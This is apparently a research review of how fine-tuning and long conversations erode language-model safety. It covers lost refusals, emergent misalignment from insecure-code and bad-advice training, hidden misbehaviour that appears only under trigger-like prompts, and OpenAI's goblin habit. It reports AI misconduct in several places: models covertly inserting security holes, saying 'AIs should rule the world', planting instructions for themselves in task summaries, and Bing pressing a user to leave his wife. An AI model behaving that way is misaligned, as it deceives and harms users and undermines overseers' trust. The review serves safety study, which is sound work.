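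In both models, fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well, in which case better coverage would help.

Both models are long obsolete, and few businesses would train on anything as broad as Alpaca. The study showed that harmless data can weaken refusals, but not how often this happens to real customers. Fine-tuning intended to remove safeguards does so far more thoroughly than fine-tuning on harmless data.

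### Which harmless examples do the damage

Later experiments needed much less data. Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals to a model's last layers and found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise compliance with harmful requests from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. But the researchers did the safety training themselves and used far less of it than a large developer would, so a commercial model might keep its refusals through more fine-tuning.

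Several groups have investigated whether particular training examples cause the problem. Habibe and Jin (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, link the risk to structural and linguistic patterns in harmless-looking data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the success rate of jailbreaks on models that take spoken input rose from single digits to as much as 87% after training on specially selected harmless recordings. This is close to a worst case, since no ordinary customer would choose data that way.

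Wang and colleagues, who tracked how Qwen3 8B's weights drift during fine-tuning, developed a risk score for single examples. They calculate how one training step on an example would change the weights, then compare that change with the unsafe and safe directions they had used to track the drift:

$$\mathrm{risk}(z) = \sum_m \big[\cos(u_m, d_m) - \cos(u_m, s_m)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $m$ runs over the parts of the model that the training adjusts, and $u_m$ is the change to part $m$. $d_m$ and $s_m$ are the unsafe and safe directions for that part. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high score marks an example that pushes the model towards unsafe answers. The cosine ignores the size of the change. An earlier version that counted size gave high scores to examples with short answers even when they did no more damage than others.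 Scores from one model were also informative about models of other designs and sizes.

A customer can't assume that a dataset is safe once the riskiest examples have been removed, although this finding suggests that removing them could help. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and all three broke the safeguards to a similar degree. The two findings may be compatible. If any 100 examples are enough to destroy most refusals in a lightly trained model, the experiment can't show much difference between riskier and safer examples. A model whose refusals are harder to remove might reveal the difference.

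In experiments with small Llama and Gemma models, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards lasted longer when the developer's original safety examples were less similar to the customer's data. A developer could use this finding for a single known customer, but it is harder to apply to a model with thousands of customers whose data the developer has never seen.

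### Audits of medical and legal models

Medical models provide more realistic evidence than Alpaca, because developers have released many of them along with the general models they started from, and outsiders can test both. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in three-turn conversations, includes two such pairs. Higher scores are safer. Qwen3 8B scored 5.60 and its medical version 4.50, while Qwen3 32B scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. The larger model lost more, as Ji's spring theory of alignment would predict, but two pairs are far too few to confirm it.

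*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3 8B with another medical version of the model, which did worse on every safety measure in the study. One measure used pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The medical version made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for the original. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the training had made no difference (by Fisher's exact test, which the study used), so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The medical version's worse results across all the measures are more persuasive than any single comparison.

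Medical training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical models that might direct a care robot. Three of them, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than the models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer, and for MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. The researchers conclude that medical training can preserve safety, but only if developers design it to.

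*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit so far. It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Fine-tuning caused large changes in safety, and many models improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, small updates can compromise safeguards whatever the size of the model. Two of the four researchers work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation that also published a report called *Out of Tune*.

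Other accounts look less mixed. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library of tools for finding and repairing this damage, describes harmless fine-tuning as eroding alignment and making models more likely to comply with harmful requests. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning mostly weakens refusals but can improve or worsen other behaviour, such as the safety of medical advice. Another is that researchers who offer a repair tend to study models that need one, whereas Khan and colleagues set out to check whether safety carries over. Their mixed results are probably the better guide to what a customer should expect, and they make it hard to predict the outcome from the original model's test results.

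The choice of language makes the effect of fine-tuning harder to predict. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that compliance with harmful requests became four times as common in some settings, and that the size of the change depended on the languages of both the training data and the test. A firm that trains a model in one language and checks its safety only in English could therefore miss the problem.

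### What a customer-service team would miss

A customer usually fine-tunes a model to improve its performance on one task, and its score on that task normally improves. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on medical exam questions reached 79% accuracy on them, but it also gave harmful answers to between 33% and 38% of the prompts on three safety tests. A customer who checked only the exam score would not have noticed this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of the loss of safety.

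Even a careful team can miss a loss of intended behaviour when fine-tuning a support chatbot. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from real customer-support conversations. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant with access to someone's details must judge what is appropriate to share. They also ran two public tests, one of malicious tasks for agents and one of general knowledge.

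| Behaviour | Result after training on support conversations |
|---|---|
| General knowledge and common sense | Unchanged or better |
| Refusing plainly malicious tasks | Changed by at most 2% |
| Sharing personal details only where appropriate | 17% worse (GPT-4o mini), 19% worse (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Truthfulness, and consistency between similar questions | Not measured |

A team that checked only the first two rows would have approved both models. The losses in the third row are relative to the original accuracy. If that accuracy was about 90%, as in a related experiment with the same kind of test, mistakes about privacy rose from about 10 in every 100 scenarios to about 26.

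The related experiment helps explain the cause. Goel and colleagues wrote 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked permission before looking through emails or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, which was acceptable in that role. Models trained on the answers that asked permission lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy on the privacy scenarios. Models trained on the answers that didn't ask lost 70% on average, although the scenarios had nothing to do with office work. These models had apparently learned a general habit of using any information they could access.

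Training on empathetic conversations also damaged privacy, by 20–24%, but training on school mathematics hardly affected it. The damage therefore depended on the kind of training data, not on fine-tuning as such. A business has good commercial reasons to train a support model to be attentive and show initiative, but doing so means choosing the kind of data that carries the risk.

The provider's checks may not catch this either. OpenAI assesses each model fine-tuned on its service in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Two categories cover sensitive data that violates OpenAI's policies, but judging whether a passenger's phone number belongs in a reply to the passenger's employer is a different skill. Whatever checks OpenAI ran at the time did not stop the researchers from using the models they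 had trained. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Smaller open models can also lose their refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. The models strongly refused an average of 42.6% of a set of adversarial prompts before fine-tuning and fewer than 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the training data still contained customers' personal details. Models trained on that data sometimes leaked identifying details when answering philosophical questions, and tended to bring their answers back to bookings.

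The two support studies found different results for refusals, which held up in OpenAI's models and collapsed in the open ones. Stronger original training may have protected the OpenAI models, but the studies also used different data and tests. Both found that a team can harm privacy by training on its own support records, the data it is most likely to have.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Differences of about two points mean little on a test of 330 requests, so using more than 250 examples had no measurable benefit. All three rates were still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

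Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo's smallest run, but that run had used only 100 harmless examples. The ten were therefore a substantial addition, while 1,000 refusals are about 2% of a collection the size of Alpaca. The share of safety data may matter more than the number of examples. Neither result shows how the examples affect privacy or honesty. Qi's team did not measure whether the safety examples reduced task performance or caused needless refusals, which a support team would want to know before adding thousands of refusals to its data.

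Another approach is to limit how the weights can change. Many customers already do this to save money by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals, as did a training method that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights have little effect. Both methods gave less protection as the training data grew. The medical model with 79% accuracy and poor safety scores was also trained with LoRA, so using LoRA does not guarantee safety. *RefusalGuard* adds a constraint that protects the internal features behind refusals, and reports a better balance between safety and task performance than LoRA alone on medical questions and general instructions.

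A customer can also repair the model after fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a safety add-on that can be reused across different fine-tuned models, and tests it on five model families and four tasks. Fine-tuning had raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%. The add-on lowered it to 28.4%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, and task accuracy stayed at 90.1%. More than a quarter of attacks still succeeded, mainly because the original models were already weak. *SafeTune* points out that repairs confined to one part of the weights assume that safety can be separated from ability there, an assumption a customer should test.

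Screening training data for toxic text does not help when the data is harmless, because there is nothing to filter out. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead proposes selecting training examples to control side effects on other behaviour. Removing personal details from support records is simpler and directly reduces leaks. Choudhari and Singh regard it as a safety measure as well as a legal requirement, but it is not sufficient, because their models lost most of their strong refusals even when the data contained no personal details.

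All of these remedies can fail without anyone noticing, so the customer needs to retest the model after training. One test is not enough, because Khan's team often found that safety tests gave conflicting results for the same model. Results from one training run may also not apply to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compares 150 versions made from two models and two datasets, and reports surprisingly large differences in safety after trivial changes to the set-up. A customer should therefore test the exact version it plans to release, and test again whenever it retrains, even on the same data.

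For the support chatbot, a useful retest would include questions about somebody else's booking, harmful requests unrelated to travel, and questions that the firm's records can't answer, where the honest reply is that the assistant doesn't know. It would also ask the same question in several wordings. The team should run these tests on the original model too, so that it can see what changed after training. This takes staff time, but it costs much less than the developer's original safety work and measures the behaviour the firm cares about. Retesting, together with a reasonable share of safety examples, is the best-supported precaution available to an ordinary customer.

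### Who can still fine-tune

Fewer customers can now fine-tune a leading commercial model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it ended new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, but it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, eight days after new training ends.

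OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

Customers who switch to prompts will avoid this problem, because the model's weights stay as OpenAI released them. Others will keep training models. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, thinks a small elite of firms such as Cursor is training models more than ever, while most others now work on prompts, tools and tests. In May 2026 businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The previous November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting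 Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reported that the Claude service offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, with safety mitigations in place.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it privately, so the developer cannot inspect the data or block an unsafe result. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI released its own open-weight gpt-oss models without safeguards designed to resist tampering. A business that leaves OpenAI's service for an open-weight model therefore loses OpenAI's safety check in 13 categories, unless it builds a replacement.

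Many businesses use models that somebody else has fine-tuned. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) collected records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found nearly 50,000 with valid files for LoRA or similar add-ons. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines popular small models from the same site and notes that organisations that reuse them often lack a full account of how the supplier trained them. Some of the descriptions published with the models have no safety notes. A business that reuses one of these models can't screen the training data or adjust the training run, so it can only test the model, patch it or choose another.

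### Who is responsible for a modified model

In the European Union, most customers who fine-tune a general-purpose model do not take over the legal duties that the AI Act imposes on its original provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer becomes a provider if its training uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. If the customer can't find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is instead one-third of $10^{23}$ operations for most models and one-third of $10^{25}$ for the most powerful ones.

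Ordinary fine-tuning is far below this limit. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the limit. Three thousand support conversations of 500 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens. The limit also doesn't depend on how much the model's behaviour changes, so fine-tuning on 100 examples could remove most of a model's refusals without the customer counting as its provider.

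The customer does answer for the product it builds. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name must test it and manage its risks, even if another company trained the model. The high-risk rules don't cover most customer-service chatbots, and the EU is phasing them in later than the rules for general-purpose models.

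The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then supplies it to others, is liable as if it were the manufacturer. The directive doesn't specify how much fine-tuning counts as substantial, so courts will have to decide whether fine-tuning on a few thousand support conversations is enough.

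## Does a habit rewarded in one setting stay there?

Developers can rely on repairing a product by changing what its training rewards only if they can predict what else will change. A reward meant for one optional feature might alter the whole product, including parts that nobody thought to retest. Supporters of the repair view expect to find and manage these side effects. But if post-training mostly selects among characters that a model learned in pretraining, rewarding one trait could also bring out the other traits of a character that has it, and developers would have much less control over the result.

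### OpenAI's goblins

The fullest public account of a habit spreading through a released product concerns ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. It showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

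Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

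The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, not mentions of goblins, but creature metaphors happened to score well.

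OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. According to the solution to the RLHF objective, creature words should become no more common where they earn no extra reward. But the solution assumes that training can adjust the answer to each request independently, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. The model learned to favour creature words almost regardless of the prompt, which is roughly what the solution would predict if the reward were the same with and without it.

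Equal proportional increases can differ greatly in absolute size. A threefold rise takes 30 mentions per thousand answers to 90, but takes 0.4 per thousand only to 1.2. A developer could easily miss the second increase when testing the ordinary product, even though it is the version most users would be getting.

### How model outputs return to the training data

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit:

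1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses such words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers go into the supervised training data for instruction tuning.
5. The model learns from that data to use the words even more readily.

The fourth step lets a habit outlive the reward that caused it. Imitation alone should roughly preserve a habit, since a model trained on answers that mention goblins 1% of the time will learn to mention them about 1% of the time. The habit grows if the answers developers keep for training are also more likely to contain it. If answers with goblins were 1.5 times as likely to be kept as answers without them, the odds of a goblin would rise 1.5-fold in each round and about 7.6-fold over five rounds. Recycling answers can also separate a habit from its original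 setting. If answers written under a Nerdy prompt went into the data without that prompt, the model would learn to write that way for everyone, though OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and its supervised data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

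Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It told the model never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that users could run to remove the instruction.

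The matching rise with and without the prompt is good evidence that the habit spread. It is less certain how much the recycled data contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without it. Recycling is also common outside OpenAI. Other models generated most of Tülu 3's instruction data, for example, so a habit could pass from one developer's model to another's. Filtering works for goblins because a program can search for the word. A habit of overstating confidence or leaving out a warning would be much harder to filter out.

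### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Nature published the study in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reported that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, one answer was that "AIs should rule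 the world".

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect also varied between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba.

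Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misbehaviour. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those in the original insecure-code dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have written the code for a class, whereas secretly adding security holes to a user's program implies bad intentions.

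Later work found that a model trained on that control can also give bad answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then put the test questions in a similar classroom framing. The model gave bad answers 7.1% of the time with this framing and almost never with the ordinary wording. GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time with the same framing.

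The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones.

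The OpenAI team also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, which makes this result more like the goblin case. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer and contains far less information than a written example, so the broader misbehaviour must have depended on something the model had already learned.

### Persona features

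To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on the test questions. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see which changed the model's behaviour.

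The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to text such as quotations from war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other influential features were linked to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers think the training examples are more probable if they come from a character who gives bad advice, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits. The persona selection model from Anthropic's researchers is based on the same idea.

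The experiments show that these features can cause and suppress the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the features don't turn all bad behaviour on or off together. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. Weakening it almost completely repaired the model trained on insecure code, but only partly repaired the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports that changes strong enough to cause misbehaviour sometimes made the answers incoherent.

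Training on bad advice also weakens some of a model's internal features. In a follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker where an assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misbehaviour below 1% in all the badly trained models while keeping their answers coherent. Many of the other weakened features could also help repair a bad model, but suppressing them in a good model did little to corrupt it, so the loss of the assistant's usual character probably isn't enough to explain the misbehaviour.

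### Replications and doubts in 2026

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the original study was published found the result highly unexpected. Later researchers have confirmed it in GPT-4o but have often failed to find it in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, twice each with different random seeds, and had an AI judge score how they completed 240 neutral sentences. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored on a ten-point scale.

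| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No effect found | No effect found |

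Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs. Size may well matter, but the type of bad data seems to matter too. *Model Organisms* reports the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters with other harmful datasets. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave bad answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Insecure code may be a weak trigger in smaller models. Even *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which argues that the effect draws on characters already in the model, describes it as far less universal than the first results suggested.

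Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the spread to training for too long. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and had not yet become significantly worse on other questions. In five of the seven runs where the spread occurred, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This would be an easy precaution, except that a developer has to measure the spread to know when to stop. Stopping early may also not prevent the spread entirely. When the researchers used adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

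Misbehaviour is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the overall rate of bad answers depends on the judge, the questions and the cut-off score. Models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

### Small errors and small corrections

If the effects of training spread widely, a small mistake in a reward or a dataset can do a lot of damage. But a small amount of good training could also improve behaviour widely. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's beneficial-traits study, in which 5% of the training improved behaviour on many unrelated tests.

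Wang and colleagues found that the damage from training on insecure code was easy to reverse. Retraining on 120 examples of secure code, compared with the 6,000 insecure examples that had caused the problem, reduced bad answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently reduced bad answers on other topics without removing the habit of writing insecure code.

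The comparison between 120 and 6,000 also makes good training look more effective than it is. The retraining restored a character that OpenAI had already built with extensive post-training, which is presumably much easier than teaching a new one. The 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the smallest number of bad examples that would have caused harm.

Quick repair has not worked in every study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved even when they tried to corrupt it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could corrupt a repaired model again. A result from one model doesn't overturn OpenAI's,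 but it is a good reason to check whether other repairs depend on something as trivial as length.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The resulting model passed the standard tests. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that prompt. That rate is still low, and the training on good conversation had removed most of the problem.

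Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misbehavior. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the standard questions but gave bad answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but gave bad answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing.

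These results matter for real products because bad examples usually enter training among many good ones. Wang and colleagues found that broad misbehaviour appeared on ordinary tests only once wrong answers made up about 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data, far more than a careful developer would let through. The mixing experiments make those thresholds less reassuring. On present evidence, a little good training does much to prevent misbehaviour in ordinary situations, but developers can't assume it does the same in situations that resemble the bad data.

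### Which habits travel

OpenAI's rule of thumb for predicting how a habit will spread is to imagine what sort of person would excel at the training task, then ask how that person would behave elsewhere. This explains fairly well why training a model to sabotage a stranger's code has different effects from training it to write the same code for a class. It would have been less help in predicting the goblins, because a playful nerd could have many verbal habits and the rule doesn't single out that one. The rule also doesn't predict how far a habit will spread. The same insecure code changed some models and not others, and for three of the 12 open models the result depended on the random seed.

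A more exact method might start from the base model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses similarities in a model's internal representations to study how behaviours spread, and examines whether that spread would be surprising given the base model. If such similarities reliably predicted which behaviours change together, developers could check a new dataset before training on it.

A habit rewarded in one setting does not always spread to others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a behaviour only when a cue was present and penalised it elsewhere, and it spread little to prompts unlike the cue. OpenAI's account of the goblins mentions no such penalty outside the Nerdy personality. Adding one would be a sensible precaution for any optional mode, although OpenAI could not have penalised goblins before it knew it was rewarding them.

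### Whether anyone would notice a harmful habit

The goblin habit was very easy to notice. It was funny, it involved a few searchable words, and both users and employees reported it. OpenAI still first measured it in November and found the cause only several months later, after releasing GPT-5.4. A tendency to recommend slightly less secure software would be harder to notice, because it would have no telltale word and most users couldn't recognise it.

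Wang and colleagues found a harmful habit of this kind while studying something else. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Training on harmless text written by people made the habit worse. OpenAI had not known about the habit, though it was far more serious than a fondness for goblins. However, the model was not a public product and had presumably received less scrutiny than one.

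Developers sometimes catch rare faults. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six kinds of misbehaviour from the previous six months. One had occurred in just 27 cases during training, when an unreleased model planted instructions for itself in the summaries it wrote to keep track of long tasks. Finding so few cases suggests that someone was looking closely, but it doesn't show how many other habits went unnoticed.

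Internal features might give earlier warning than tests of behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on data that included 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, while the model still scored 0% on their test for misbehaviour. They could also find that feature among the 100 largest changes using only the training data. However, they needed a test for the specific misbehaviour to show that the feature affected behaviour, and no such test would exist for an unknown habit.

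## Does trained behaviour hold in long conversations and under changed instructions?

A product's behaviour can also change without further training, because a model's answer depends on all the text it receives. The request $x$ in the RLHF objective includes the system prompt, any notes the product has stored about the user, and every message in the conversation up to and including the latest. Training shapes behaviour most reliably for requests like those in the training set. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, note that developers often train and test safeguards on isolated messages, where the model gets one message from a person in crisis and a grader scores the reply.

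After 50 exchanges, nearly all of $x$ is earlier conversation, and the model wrote about half of it. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so 50 agreeable replies make another one more likely. Memory, which carries information from one chat to the next, adds text that no rater saw with the question. A new system prompt changes the start of every conversation as soon as a company introduces it. None of this changes the model's weights, so a new chat with the old system prompt and no memory restores the original behaviour.

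### Bing Chat in February 2023

The first well-known failure in a long conversation involved a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine and opened to a limited group of users. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours, during which it declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Roose came away "deeply unsettled", as Fortune (2023) reported.

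After the first week of testing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. That week 71% of users gave Bing's AI-written answers a thumbs-up, so the ratings alone would have revealed little of these problems.

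Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited conversations with its chatbot to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It later raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to go further. The cap kept the chatbot in the short exchanges where it behaved well. That suits a search engine, but it would ruin a product that people use for company or for a long piece of work.

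### OpenAI's admission and the lawsuits

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT. Its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI said it was strengthening these safeguards and studying how to make them last across separate conversations.

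People have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives. One mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

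These are allegations, and OpenAI is contesting at least one related case. A woman has sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuits cannot show how often safeguards fail, because they start from cases in which people were harmed.

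### How many users are in distress, and what retraining changed

Two months after the admission, OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated responses. The table shows OpenAI's estimate of how many users show each sign in a given week, and how often the August and October versions of GPT-5 behaved as intended in automated tests on difficult conversations. The last column shows how clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o.

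| Possible sign | Weekly users | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
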